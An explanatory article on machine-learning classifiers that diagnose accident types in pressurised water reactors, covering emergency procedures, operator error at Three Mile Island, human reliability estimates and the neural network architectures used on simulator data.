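# AI identification of accident types for nuclear plant operators, and how explanations affect operators' trust

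## Accidents, procedures and the crew in a nuclear control room

AI accident identification in a nuclear power plant uses a machine-learning model to determine from sensor readings which accident has begun and display its name to the control room crew. Researchers have built such models since the early 1990s, nearly always with data from plant simulators, because real accidents are rare. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns the current readings to one of a fixed list of accident types, such as a coolant pipe break or a ruptured steam generator tube. Identifying the accident within seconds can save the crew time, but a wrong diagnosis can lead them to follow the wrong procedure. Operators therefore need some way to tell when to disregard the model, and some designers add an explanation to each diagnosis for that purpose.

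How much a crew benefits from being told the accident type depends on what it would do without that information. The emergency procedures determine what it would do, and they are hard to understand without some knowledge of plant physics.

### Heat, and the ways to lose control of it

Most of the studies concern the pressurised water reactor. Pumps drive water through its core at about 155 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps the water liquid at more than 300°C. The hot water then flows through thousands of thin tubes inside the steam generators (most plants have two to four) and heats a separate body of water outside the tubes. This second body of water boils, and its steam drives the turbine. A condenser then turns the steam back into water, which feedwater pumps return to the steam generators. A partly filled tank called the pressuriser sets the pressure on the reactor side, and its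 water level is the crew's main indication of how much coolant that side holds.

A reactor trip drops the control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material that the reaction left in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is 6 or 7 per cent of full power just after the trip and around 1 per cent some hours later, which is still tens of megawatts in a large reactor. Nearly everything the crew does next is meant to remove that heat and keep the fuel under water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets five criteria for emergency cooling systems. According to the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Advanced Manual*, they include a temperature limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) for the metal cladding around the fuel and a requirement that cooling last as long as the decay heat does.

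In a loss-of-coolant accident, or LOCA, water escapes from the reactor side of the plant through a break or a stuck-open valve. A large break empties the system in well under a minute, and the core then depends on emergency injection to cover it again. The worst place for a large break is the cold leg, the pipe that returns cooled water to the core, because steam from the core has to pass through a steam generator and a pump to get out, and the pressure it builds up slows the refilling. A small break drains water over minutes or hours, and the steam generators have to go on removing part of the heat. Water can also escape through the pressuriser's relief valves, which open when pressure runs too high. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual* describes the remotely operated block valves that a crew can use to shut off a leaking relief valve. At Three Mile Island in 1979, water escaped through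 a relief valve that had stuck open.

A steam generator tube rupture is a small LOCA in which reactor water flows through the broken tube into the steam side. The steam lines lead out of the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, so the leaked water can escape it. The other two common accident types begin on the steam side. A steam line break removes too much heat from the reactor coolant, which cools and shrinks. After a loss of feedwater, the steam generators boil dry and remove too little heat.

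| Accident type | Reactor-side pressure and pressuriser level | Coolant temperature | Steam generators | Radiation and containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large LOCA | Collapse within seconds | Falls with the pressure, while the fuel may heat up | No early difference between them | Containment pressure, radiation and sump level rise fast |
| Small LOCA | Fall over minutes; pressure may then level off | Near its usual value after a trip, then drifts down | No early difference between them | Same signs, slower and weaker |
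| Tube rupture | Fall over minutes | As in a small LOCA | Level rises in the damaged one | Radiation on the steam side; containment normal |
| Steam line break | Fall as the coolant shrinks | Falls quickly | Pressure falls without control | No radiation; containment pressure rises if the break is inside |
| Loss of feedwater | Rise as the coolant warms and swells | Rises | Levels fall in all of them | Normal at first |

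Reactor-side pressure falls in four of the five rows, so a crew watching only that reading could not tell a pipe break from a burst tube or a broken steam line. To tell them apart, the crew also needs readings from the steam side and the radiation monitors, and some of these arrive late.

### The crew, and the two kinds of trouble it handles

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the usual crew in its safety guide SSG-76. A shift supervisor runs the plant and starts the emergency procedures. One or two reactor operators work the controls, some countries add a turbine operator, and field operators look after equipment outside the control room. A safety engineer or technical adviser has an independent role, which in an accident includes comparing the plant's behaviour with what the safety analysis predicts. American plants call this person the shift technical advisor. The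 NRC's training text *Conduct of Operations* lists the other positions as shift manager, unit supervisor, unit operator and non-licensed operator. A diagnosis therefore usually passes between several people before anyone acts on it, which matters when interpreting experiments that test operators one at a time.

Many of the problems this crew handles are not emergencies. A failed pump or drifting valve that leaves the reactor running is an abnormal event, and the crew responds with an abnormal operating procedure. Choi and Lee (2020), in *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System*, reserve the word "accident" for more serious deviations, in which the protection system trips the reactor. Some of these accidents require the emergency operating procedures.

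Many AI studies cover only abnormal events, and identifying these is a different task from identifying emergencies. The APR1400, a Korean reactor of 1,400 megawatts, has 82 abnormal operating procedures with 224 sub-procedures, each with its own entry conditions, and the first sign of trouble may be a slight drift in a few readings. In an emergency, there are fewer possible events to consider and the symptoms are much stronger, but operators have less time and mistakes have worse consequences. Accuracy on one task is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the other.

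### The first steps after a trip

Westinghouse's generic guideline *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1983), which crews know as E-0, illustrates what happens in those minutes. The left column of each step lists a check and its expected result, and the right column lists what to do if that result does not appear.

The first fourteen steps are immediate actions. The crew confirms that the rods are in, neutron flux is falling, the turbine has tripped and at least one emergency electrical supply is live. It then checks whether safety injection, the emergency supply of water to the reactor, has started or should start. The generic text leaves the thresholds for starting it blank. In one plant's version, *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1984), the crew starts injection if it cannot keep the pressuriser level above 5 per cent or if the coolant comes within 30°F of boiling. If injection is not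 needed, the crew switches to a guideline for milder events. Otherwise it goes on to check valves, pumps, fans and containment spray, starting by hand any equipment that should have started automatically.

Steps 15 to 22 continue in the same vein, with flows, coolant temperature, relief valves and the question whether to stop the main coolant pumps. Up to this point the crew has hardly needed to know what broke. The sorting comes in three consecutive steps:

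- At step 23 the crew looks at steam generator pressures. If one is falling without control, or has already gone, it turns to guideline E-2, for a generator that has lost its steam-side integrity.
- At step 24 it looks for radiation in the gas drawn off the condenser and in the water bled from the steam generators. Either sign leads to E-3, for tube rupture.
- At step 25 it looks at radiation, pressure and sump level in the containment. An abnormal value leads to E-1, for loss of coolant.

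The order of the checks matters because a crew that started with the containment could mistake a steam line break inside it for a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), since both raise the pressure there.

The procedure checks for a tube rupture more than once because a radiation monitor can miss it. At step 5, the crew makes sure that the lines that bleed and sample the steam generators are shut, which can leave the monitor without fresh water to measure. The crew goes to E-3 at step 29 if the level in a steam generator keeps rising uncontrollably, or at step 30 if there is any other radiation on the steam side. At step 31, the crew checks for radiation in the auxiliary building, which may mean that coolant is escaping outside the containment. If the crew reaches step 40 without identifying the accident, it returns to step 20.

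The procedures for the Korean APR1400 separate the two jobs more sharply. In *Concept of an intelligent operator support system for initial emergency responses*, Kang and Lee (2022) describe a first procedure for securing the plant's critical safety functions, such as core cooling and containment integrity, and a second for diagnosis, which is a flowchart. If the symptoms match a known accident, the crew moves to the recovery procedure for that accident, and the shift technical advisor rechecks the safety functions every 15 minutes. If nothing matches, the crew restores the functions one by one in order of priority. Kang and Lee add that the Westinghouse procedures have no equally detailed flowchart, so operators must rely more on their own knowledge. They propose software to take over this whole opening phase, using a neural network for the diagnosis.

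### Does the crew need a name at all?

An obvious objection to software that identifies accidents is that crews don't need it if emergency procedures work without a diagnosis. Until Three Mile Island, these procedures were event-based: the crew first identified the accident and then followed the procedure for it. The industry moved away from this approach forty years ago. The IAEA's *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) describes its limits. The crew cannot give the best response until it has identified the accident correctly, and analysts can study only a finite number of events in advance. Most event-based procedures also assume that the accident will unfold in a set way, and because they are not linked, a crew that faces a steam line break and a LOCA together has no method to follow. The IAEA therefore prefers symptom-based procedures,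 in which the crew acts on the state of the plant "without the need for accident diagnosis". Similarly, where a plant does not build on generic guidelines, the NRC (2007) expects it to order the steps so that the crew can limit the damage before it has diagnosed the event.

In the opening minutes, the crew can shut the reactor down, start injection, feed the steam generators and seal the containment without diagnosing the accident. Loss of heat sink, one of the main accident types, needs no diagnosis in E-0. If the crew cannot get enough emergency feedwater into the steam generators at step 16, it goes straight to the guideline for that accident, whatever the cause.

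After that, some actions depend on knowing what has failed, and tube rupture is the clearest case. The crew must know that a tube has broken, and in which steam generator, so that it can close off that generator, cool the reactor with the undamaged ones, and lower reactor-side pressure until water stops flowing through the broken tube. It must also stop safety injection soon enough, because the pumps would otherwise keep feeding the leak and could fill the damaged generator with water. But in a LOCA, stopping the same pumps too early can uncover the core.

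A LOCA outside the containment is rarer than one inside it, but worse in one respect, because the spilled water is lost instead of collecting in a sump from which pumps can recirculate it. According to the NRC manual, core damage is expected soon after the storage tank runs dry. The manual puts this accident's share of the total core damage risk at about 3.6 per cent for the Surry plant in Virginia and well below that for Sequoyah in Tennessee. One reason for the difference is that Sequoyah's operators, if they recognise the leak, may be able to stop it by closing the low-pressure injection valves.

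The most thorough attempt to do without accident names also ends up using one. AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report for a British version of the EPR reactor, notes that failures can combine without limit but leave the plant in only a limited number of physical states. Six functions describe the state, including the coolant inventory and the integrity of the steam generators, and the crew uses them to pick a strategy "irrespective of the sequence of events or failures". An automatic diagnosis system displays the strategy rather than an accident type, and operators can open a page that highlights the path through its logic. But one of the eight strategies for accidents that start with the reactor circuit closed is cold shutdown "with steam generator tube rupture". A leaking tube can be called a state of the plant rather than an event, but the crew has to find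 the leak either way.

A second worry about relying on symptoms alone is that different accidents can share them. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a 1983 study by Wood-Leaver and Associates from the first years of the new procedures, warned that a narrow focus on a few safety functions could leave operators with an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. Present practice combines diagnosis with monitoring of symptoms. In the Westinghouse set, the crew ends up in a guideline for a named accident, but from step 28 of E-0 it also monitors the safety functions, so it can notice if the diagnosis was wrong. This limits the harm of a wrong diagnosis but does not remove it. Choi and Lee distinguish "global" misdiagnosis, in which the crew selects the wrong procedure, from "local" misdiagnosis, in which it misunderstands a task or a reading. They regard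 the global kind as potentially more serious because a whole series of tasks follows from it.

So a classifier could help in a fairly narrow part of the procedures, either the sorting at steps 23 to 31 or the flowchart in the APR1400. It could get the crew to the right guideline sooner, or catch a tube rupture whose radiation signal is late. If it had only one category for tube rupture, it would help less than it seems to, because the crew would still have to find the damaged steam generator.

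The effect of an AI diagnosis depends on the operators who read it. Trust is an operator's attitude that a system will help in a situation of uncertainty and risk. Reliance is the act of following the system's diagnosis. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Trust and reliance do not always match. An operator who doubts a displayed tube rupture may still isolate the steam generator because nobody on the crew has a better explanation. Another may believe the diagnosis but wait for the radiation monitor before touching a valve.

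## How time pressure and mental load lead to wrong diagnoses

Trained crews sometimes misdiagnose accidents, and their mistakes follow patterns. In the 1990s the NRC developed ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) to predict mistakes in which operators deliberately take an action that seems right but makes the accident worse. Its developers reviewed accidents in nuclear plants and other industries and concluded that few serious errors are random. Most happen when the plant behaves in ways that the crew's training, procedures and displays have not prepared them for. The developers call this situation an "error-forcing context". An NRC advisory committee wanted a different name because the term also covers contexts that make an error no more likely than usual.

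### Four stages of a response

ATHEANA divides an operator's response into detection, situation assessment, response planning and execution.

The typical error in detection is missing a reading. A control room has more readings than anyone can watch, so operators choose where to look based on what they think is happening in the plant. They will usually notice a flashing alarm anyway, but they may miss a gauge on a back panel. They also tend to look for readings that would confirm their view and neglect those that could refute it.

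Situation assessment, which includes diagnosis, is the attempt to explain the readings. The typical error is to misinterpret a reading. Operators may mistake an abnormal value for a normal one, blame a faulty instrument, or fit the value into an explanation they already hold. They may also look for a new explanation and settle on a wrong one. Recent events, frequent events and textbook cases come to mind first, so operators can easily mistake a rare accident for a familiar one that it resembles. Psychologists call it a fixation error when someone keeps the first explanation despite new evidence against it.

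In response planning, the typical error is to follow the wrong plan. A wrong diagnosis is often the cause, but a crew can also diagnose the accident correctly and still put off a step in the procedure because of its consequences, such as contaminating a building or shutting the plant for a long clean-up. Telling such a crew the name of the accident would not help much. In errors of execution, the operator intends to do the right thing but forgets a postponed step, loses their place in the procedure or slips into a more familiar sequence of actions.

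Time pressure and mental load cause errors mainly by impairing situation assessment. Mental load is the share of an operator's limited attention and memory that a task uses. Familiar tasks use little, and operators can process a lot of information at once. In a confusing accident, they have to reason slowly, one item at a time, and they take shortcuts to save effort. A common shortcut is to stop analysing once they find a plausible explanation. Time pressure encourages this because waiting for more evidence has its own risks, and a crew busy with other tasks is less likely to revise the explanation later.

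At this stage, a classifier would give operators a ready-made first explanation by naming the accident type. Nothing in ATHEANA suggests that they would abandon a wrong explanation more readily because a machine supplied it.

### Three Mile Island

At 04:00 on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater while running at 97 per cent power. Pressure on the reactor side rose, a relief valve on the pressuriser opened, and the reactor tripped. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, causing a small loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA).

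The times below come from the NRC's *Representations of Selected Operational Events from an ATHEANA Perspective* and from *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (Hanna, Trieu and colleagues, 2020), which reconstructs the accident to test a diagnosis program built from logical rules.

| Time | What happened | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00:43 | Relief valve opens, then sticks | Nothing; the panel light indicates a closed valve |
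| 04:02:38 | Safety injection starts automatically | – |
| 04:05:15 | Pressuriser level is high and rising | Cuts injection to almost nothing |
| 04:08:55 | No emergency feedwater has reached the steam generators | Finds the valves closed and opens them |
| 04:14–04:20 | The tank that collects water from the relief valve bursts its safety disc | Notes the pressure drop in the tank but does not suspect a LOCA |
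| From 04:25 | The pipe behind the relief valve is hot | Twice puts it down to heat left over from the valve's first opening |
| 04:38 | Pumps are emptying the containment sump | Turns the pumps off |
| 05:14 and 05:41 | Main coolant pumps vibrate heavily | Stops them, one loop at a time |
| 06:22 | The pipe is still hot | Closes the block valve, which ends the leak |
| 07:20 | – | Restarts injection by hand |

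Two readings misled the crew at the start. The panel light depended on the electrical signal sent to the valve, so it showed the valve as closed once the signal to open it stopped. The pressuriser level, the second reading, falls in an ordinary small LOCA, but here the hole was at the top of the pressuriser, and steam forming in the core kept the level high while water escaped. The operators had trained in the US Navy's nuclear programme, where they learned to fear a completely full pressuriser because the crew can then lose control of the pressure. When they saw the level climbing, they throttled the pumps that were keeping the core covered. The plant's LOCA procedures gave no direct guidance for a leak through this valve.

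Injection stayed at or near zero for three to four hours (the NRC's accounts differ), and much of the core overheated. No other accident at a US commercial plant has caused substantial core damage.

Time pressure explains the crew's actions in the first five minutes fairly well, but not those in the next two hours. At first, with alarms going off and no feedwater, they trusted the level reading. But 2 hours and 17 minutes passed between cutting injection and closing the block valve, and evidence of a leak kept arriving. The operators knew that the relief valve had leaked slightly before the accident, so a hot pipe behind it did not alarm them. When thermometers above the core gave very high readings, they assumed the instruments were faulty. Some of the most useful gauges were on back panels, and the computer printout ran more than two hours late. According to the NRC, people who arrived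 with a change of shift discovered the open valve.

A system that displayed "loss-of-coolant accident" at 04:06 would have been early enough to save the core, but only if the crew had believed it over a status light, a level gauge and their years of naval training.

The industry changed its control rooms, procedures and training after the accident, but something similar happened at Crystal River 3 in Florida in December 1991. During start-up, a valve that sprays water into the pressuriser to lower its pressure stuck partly open, while its indicator light showed it as closed. The crew had heard at the shift briefing that the indicator was giving trouble, but they decided that pressure was falling because the coolant was cooling and shrinking, and withdrew control rods to warm it. After the reactor tripped, they blocked the automatic start of the emergency systems for six minutes, until supervisors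 told them to stop. They ended the pressure loss by closing another valve on the spray line, which a supervisor had suggested might help.

### Putting a number on misdiagnosis

Owners and regulators estimate a nuclear plant's risk by adding up the ways it could fail, including through crew error. They use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability of such errors. The best-known source is Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), which presents a method called THERP. It gives estimated error probabilities for control room tasks, and for diagnosis it uses a curve that shows the probability of failure falling as the available time increases.

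The available time is what remains after subtracting the other things that the crew has to do:

time for diagnosis = time until harm − time to detect the problem − time to carry out the response

An NRC method for estimating whether crews recover from an accident similarly separates a diagnosis phase, in which the crew realises that something is wrong and decides what to do, from an action phase, in which the crew carries out that decision.

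SPAR-H, a simpler method, replaces the curve with a few steps, which makes it convenient for a worked example. The analyst starts with a 1 in 100 chance of misdiagnosis and multiplies it by factors for eight influences, including stress, training and time. The factor for time depends on how long the crew has, compared with how long such a diagnosis normally takes:

- If the crew has about two-thirds of the normal time, the factor is 10.
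- If it has the normal time, the factor is 1.
- If it has up to twice the normal time, and more than 30 minutes, the factor is 0.1.
- If it has more than twice the normal time, and more than 30 minutes, the factor is 0.01.

If the available time is inadequate, the method treats failure as certain. The next table applies these factors to two invented accidents, with the other seven influences at their normal value of 1. It assumes that a diagnostic aid cuts the time the crew needs to ten minutes, including time to check the aid's answer.

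| | Accident with little time | Accident with more time |
|---|---|---|
| Time until harm | 30 min | 60 min |
| Detection | 2 min | 5 min |
| Carrying out the response | 12 min | 15 min |
| Left for diagnosis | 16 min | 40 min |
| Normal diagnosis time without the aid | 24 min | 25 min |
| Chance of misdiagnosis without the aid | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Normal diagnosis time with the aid | 10 min | 10 min |
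| Chance of misdiagnosis with the aid | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

By these estimates, the aid makes misdiagnosis ten times less likely in both cases. The figures are the same whether the classifier takes one second or one minute, because checking its answer takes up most of the ten minutes. With only 16 minutes to spare, even an instant, unchecked diagnosis would not improve the estimate further, because the lower factors require more than 30 minutes.

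All this assumes that the aid is right. SPAR-H has no factor for a wrong diagnosis on a screen; the closest is its factor of 50 for misleading displays. If a wrong diagnosis saves no time and this factor applies, the crew in the accident with little time would be certain to fail whenever the aid was wrong. The aid would still reduce the overall risk if it was wrong less than about 9 per cent of the time. In the accident with more time, the limit is about 2 per cent, because the crew does well without help and so has more to lose from a wrong answer. These limits are rough, because the factors used to calculate them are not very reliable.

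### How far to believe the numbers

THERP's probabilities are based on its developers' judgement and on sparse data, much of it from the 1960s and from outside the nuclear industry. The developers were open about this, and a 1980 draft published by the NRC contains explicit cautions about using the method. SPAR-H's factors are round numbers, and the analyst must decide what counts as the "normal" time for a diagnosis, which can change the result tenfold.

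It is reasonable to assume that more time means fewer errors on average, since a crew with an hour can usually do more checks than a crew with ten minutes. But this assumption fits Three Mile Island poorly, because the crew had ample time by the standards of these methods and spent it defending its first explanation. A time curve can describe a crew that is still looking for the answer much better than one that believes it has found it.

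Simulators provide some real data, and the NRC used them to produce its curves for the diagnosis phase. The largest test of the methods is the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), in which organisations from ten countries took part. Real crews worked through steam generator tube ruptures and losses of feedwater, including complex versions of both, in a full-scope simulator at Halden in Norway. Such a simulator is a replica control room driven by a model of the whole plant. Teams of analysts used more than ten methods, including SPAR-H and variants of THERP, to predict how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks and why. The researchers compared the predictions with what the crews did. Two teams applied SPAR-H, but nearly every other method had only one team, so the study could not cleanly separate the effect of a method from that of the analysts who used it.

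This kind of experiment can check whether a method ranks hard tasks above easy ones and whether crews struggle for the predicted reasons, but it can't confirm a probability of 1 in 1,000. The Halden researchers estimated failure rates using a standard statistical prior, the Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half a failure and half a success to the results. If ten crews try a task and all succeed, the estimate is 0.5 divided by 11, or about 1 in 22. The true chance could be far lower, but it would take thousands of runs to show this, and no country has enough available crews. Crews in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong, whereas ATHEANA's developers note that operators in a real plant don't expect serious trouble and want several confirming signs before they accept it.

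The study recommends better qualitative analysis, which means working out how a crew could misread a particular accident before estimating the probability that they will. Later methods have moved partly in that direction. In the NRC's IDHEAS method, analysts diagram the crew's response and use a model of how uncertain the times are. A newer version, IDHEAS-ECA, calculates the probability from a list of ways thinking can fail, using a compiled set of human error data. These methods are improvements, but a probability for one diagnosis in one accident still depends heavily on the analyst.

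### Measuring mental load

Researchers can measure workload more directly than the chance of a misdiagnosis, and have three main ways to do so. The most common is to ask people to rate the task, as in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which uses six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. The questionnaire is cheap and quick, but people usually fill it in from memory after the task.

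Another way is to give operators a secondary task, such as responding to a signal, while they carry on with the main one. If they respond more slowly, the main task is presumably taking up more of their attention. The third way is to take physiological measurements. Electrodes record brain activity or heartbeat, and infrared sensors on the forehead track oxygen in the brain's blood supply. These sensors record continuously without interrupting the operators, but a change in heart rate can have causes other than workload.

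Workload measures do not always agree with each other or with how well people perform. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1*, trained university students to act as reactor operators in a simplified control room, where they checked readings, detected changes and operated controls. Detecting changes was always the hardest task and produced the highest workload, on both desktop screens and touchscreens. But workload and performance could diverge, so a low workload rating does not guarantee that the operator is doing well. These experiments also did not measure the workload of diagnosis, because Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that require knowledge of the plant, which the students lacked.

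In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues found that automation often doesn't reduce workload. Their participants carried out emergency procedures in a simulated three-person crew, with automation that either waited for their approval before acting or acted unless they objected. The second kind leaves the operator less to do, and participants responded faster with it in some situations. In others, they reported more time pressure and a higher overall workload, especially on the simpler tasks. Operators who have to catch a wrong action before it happens face a deadline that operators who give approval do not. Physiological measures showed some effects that the participants' ratings did not. Because the study automated procedure steps, it is only indirect evidence about diagnostic aids.

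The most recent study of what real operators find stressful, *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), is based on interviews with 25 operators at Chinese plants, who had an average of 12.4 years of experience. The researchers sorted the answers into seven sources of stress. Task complexity came up most often, with 52 coded mentions, followed by emergencies and sudden changes in the plant (36), shift work and long tasks (33), alarms (29), screens and menus (27), dealing with one's own errors (18) and communication (16). The ranking may partly reflect the interview questions, because experts had advised the researchers to ask about interfaces, task complexity, emergencies and teamwork.

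Wang and colleagues also repeat an older figure, that psychological stress accounts for 47.48 per cent of errors in reported human-related incidents at nuclear plants. Their interviews can't test it, and such precision seems doubtful because stress is hard to separate from the problems that usually accompany it, such as confusing displays and lack of time. The operators' remarks about alarms are more useful for designing a diagnostic aid. They described sorting through many alarms at once under time pressure, some of them false or unimportant, and the researchers note that such alarms reduce operators' trust. A classifier that often announced accidents that were not happening would add more false alarms.

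## How a model turns sensor readings into an accident type

A classifier diagnoses an accident through a fixed series of calculations. It takes readings from a chosen set of sensors, scales them to a common range, groups the last few seconds or minutes of readings into a block, and passes the block through a neural network, which is a long chain of weighted sums. The network gives a score to every accident type on its list, and the display shows the type with the highest score. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on examples whose accident type is known.

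### The networks of the early 1990s

Uhrig's *Use of Neural Networks in the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* describes one of the first attempts, from around 1990. The researchers used data from the training simulator of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, covering seven accidents: breaks in the hot leg, cold leg, steam line and feedwater line, a loss of off-site power, a control rod ejection and a steam generator tube leak. They cut the number of readings from 80 to 27. Their network identified every accident within two minutes, even with noise added to the signals, and identified two of the seven before the plant shut down. Two minutes in, a crew would probably still be on the immediate actions of E-0. For the same task, Bartlett and Uhrig (1992) used a network that changed its number of nodes during training.

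*Nuclear Power Plant Fault-Diagnosis Using Artificial Neural Networks* (Kim, Aljundi and Bartlett, 1992) describes a network trained to identify ten events on the San Onofre plant's training simulator in California. The network received a snapshot of 33 readings from a single moment and passed them through two layers, of 22 and 10 nodes, to four outputs. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a curve that flattens at both ends. The four outputs formed a binary code that was different for each event. Training began with 20 snapshots, one from the start and one from the end of each event. The researchers then ran the network on every second of the data, added the snapshots on which it did worst to the training set, and repeated this until they had 113.

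The trained network recognised all ten events. It took 3 seconds to recognise a loss of the main feedwater pumps, 4 for a steam line break, 14 for a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) combined with a loss of off-site power, and 62 for the failure of a single coolant pump. But Kim and colleagues tested the network on the same ten runs that supplied all 113 of its training snapshots. The results therefore show that it could tell those ten recordings apart, but don't show whether it would recognise a LOCA with a different break size.

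A single snapshot also doesn't show whether a reading is rising or falling. A pressure of 13 megapascals (MPa) may be falling because of a leak or recovering after a reactor trip. Later networks therefore use readings taken over a stretch of time.

### Accidents from a simulator

Training a model requires many examples of each accident. Researchers can generate thousands of them in a simulator, since they can't deliberately cause accidents in a working reactor. They choose the fault in each simulated run, so they know which accident type the model should identify.

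Researchers often use PCTRAN, a program for ordinary desktop computers that dates from 1985. For the reactor side, it divides the coolant into a mixture of steam and water in the pressuriser and liquid water everywhere else, and keeps account of the mass and energy in each. For the liquid, the mass balance is:

change in mass per second = emergency injection − flow into the pressuriser − flow out of the break

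In a similar equation, the heat that passes to the steam generators is proportional to the temperature difference across their tubes. *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization* (Stefenon and Yow, 2026) reports that PCTRAN can simulate up to 20 malfunctions and run up to 16 times faster than real time. Korean groups often use the Compact Nuclear Simulator, which the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed to model a Westinghouse-type plant with three coolant loops. Other groups use full-scope simulators or commercial simulation platforms.

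For a long time most groups kept their simulated data private, so nobody could compare two networks on the same accidents. *An open time-series simulated dataset covering various accidents for nuclear power plants* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a shared dataset called NPPAD. It contains 1,217 runs of a three-loop pressurised water reactor, simulated in PCTRAN, covering normal operation and 17 kinds of fault. In each accident run, the plant operates at full power for 20 seconds before the fault begins, and the program records its state every 10 seconds for a little over an hour on average. Producing the runs took more than 1,350 hours on a desktop computer, even with a script to automate the mouse clicks.

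The list of faults suits the decisions crews make. Tube ruptures in steam generators A and B are separate classes, so a network trained on NPPAD can indicate which generator to isolate. Steam line breaks inside and outside the containment are also separate classes, and a leak in the auxiliary building has its own class. Qi and colleagues varied the severity of most faults, for example by changing the size of a break.

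NPPAD has only one run for each fault without a severity setting, such as a total loss of electrical power or a turbine trip, so a researcher cannot train on one example of these faults and test on another. It also leaves out accidents in which a safety system fails, because there are too many combinations to cover. The Three Mile Island accident, in which emergency feedwater was blocked, was of this kind.

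There is limited evidence that PCTRAN is realistic. Qi and colleagues compared it with measurements from unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, but few instruments survived there, and the unit was a boiling water reactor, while NPPAD covers a pressurised water reactor. For the pressurised water reactor, they checked that two simulated events followed the expected physics but did not compare them with plant measurements.

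A set of runs also represents only one plant design. *Research on a Small Modular Reactor Fault Diagnosis System* (2025) compares the same 3 cm² cold-leg break in a large reactor and in SMART, a Korean design of about 100 megawatts. In the large plant, the normal water supply makes up for much of the leak. In SMART, it can't keep up with the leak, and falling pressure trips the reactor after about 25 seconds. A network trained on the large plant would have learned the wrong pattern for SMART.

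### Choosing, scaling and cutting the readings

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe every step of their system in *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants*, so it is a convenient example. The system distinguishes normal operation, LOCA, steam line break and tube rupture in the CPR1000, a Chinese reactor with three coolant loops. They simulated 20 break sizes for each accident and recorded 26 readings every second: temperatures and flows in each loop, pressure, level and steam flow in each steam generator, pressure and level in the pressuriser, and a few values for the reactor as a whole.

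This list contains no radiation monitor or containment readings, which a crew using E-0 relies on to tell a tube rupture from a pipe break inside the containment. The network must instead use subtler signs, such as the level in the damaged steam generator. Fang and colleagues also placed every break in the same loop, so the network could not learn to identify a damaged generator in another loop.

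Next, they add random noise to the simulated readings, which are cleaner than those of a real instrument, and scale them. Without scaling, the coolant flow, which is a five-digit number in tonnes per hour, would swamp the pressuriser level, which is a few metres. The formula is:

scaled value = (reading − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If the pressure in the training data runs from 5 to 16 MPa, a normal pressure of 15.5 MPa becomes 0.95 and a pressure of 10.5 MPa becomes 0.5. A reading outside the training range gives a value below 0 or above 1, which the network was not trained on. Stefenon and Yow use the other common method, which subtracts the sensor's average from each reading and divides the result by the sensor's standard deviation.

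The last step before the readings enter the network is to select a time window. Fang and colleagues use the latest two minutes, so the network receives a table of 26 readings by 120 seconds, or 3,120 numbers. Every second, the window moves forward one second and the network makes a new diagnosis. They considered windows of one to five minutes and chose two minutes because a longer window smooths out sudden changes, while a shorter one may contain too little information to distinguish an accident from normal operation. They based this choice on how the readings vary in a LOCA, not on a comparison of diagnostic accuracy.

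The window affects how soon the network can recognise an accident. Ten seconds after a tube breaks, 110 of the 120 seconds of readings in the window still come from a healthy plant. The calculation is quick, so most of the delay comes from waiting for the symptoms to develop and fill enough of the window.

### What the different networks do with a time series

A recurrent network works through the window one second at a time and carries a set of numbers, its memory, from each second to the next. The most common kind is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which updates each number in its memory as follows:

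new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

The network calculates f and i, both between 0 and 1, from the current readings and its previous output. About 55 per cent of a memory remains after a minute if f stays at 0.99, but less than 1 per cent remains if f stays at 0.9. Training determines which changes the network retains, such as a drop in pressure at the start of the window, and which fade. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler version with fewer weights.

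A convolutional network slides filters, which are small sets of weights, along the readings. At each step, it multiplies neighbouring readings by the weights and adds up the results. With weights of −1, 0 and 1, for example, scaled pressures of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85 give −0.05. One step later, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.75 give −0.15. This filter measures how fast the pressure is falling, wherever in the window the fall occurs. The network learns its filters during training, and later layers combine their results into larger patterns.

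Short filters cover little time, so Fang and colleagues use a temporal convolutional network, in which the filters of the deeper layers skip readings:

output at time s = f₀·x(s) + f₁·x(s − d) + f₂·x(s − 2d) + …

Here x is the reading, the f values are the filter's weights, and d is the gap between the readings the filter uses. Those readings all come from time s or earlier, so the filter never uses future data. If each filter uses five readings and the gap doubles from layer to layer, five layers are enough to cover two minutes, compared with 30 layers without gaps.

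Attention lets a network compare all the moments in the window directly, however far apart they are. From the data for each moment, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query of one moment with the keys of all the others to find out how relevant each is, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the values:

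output = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

In this formula, d is the length of the keys, and the softmax function produces the weights. In a tube rupture, attention could connect the start of a fall in pressuriser pressure with a rise in steam generator level a minute later. An LSTM would have to keep the first event in its memory until the second one occurred.

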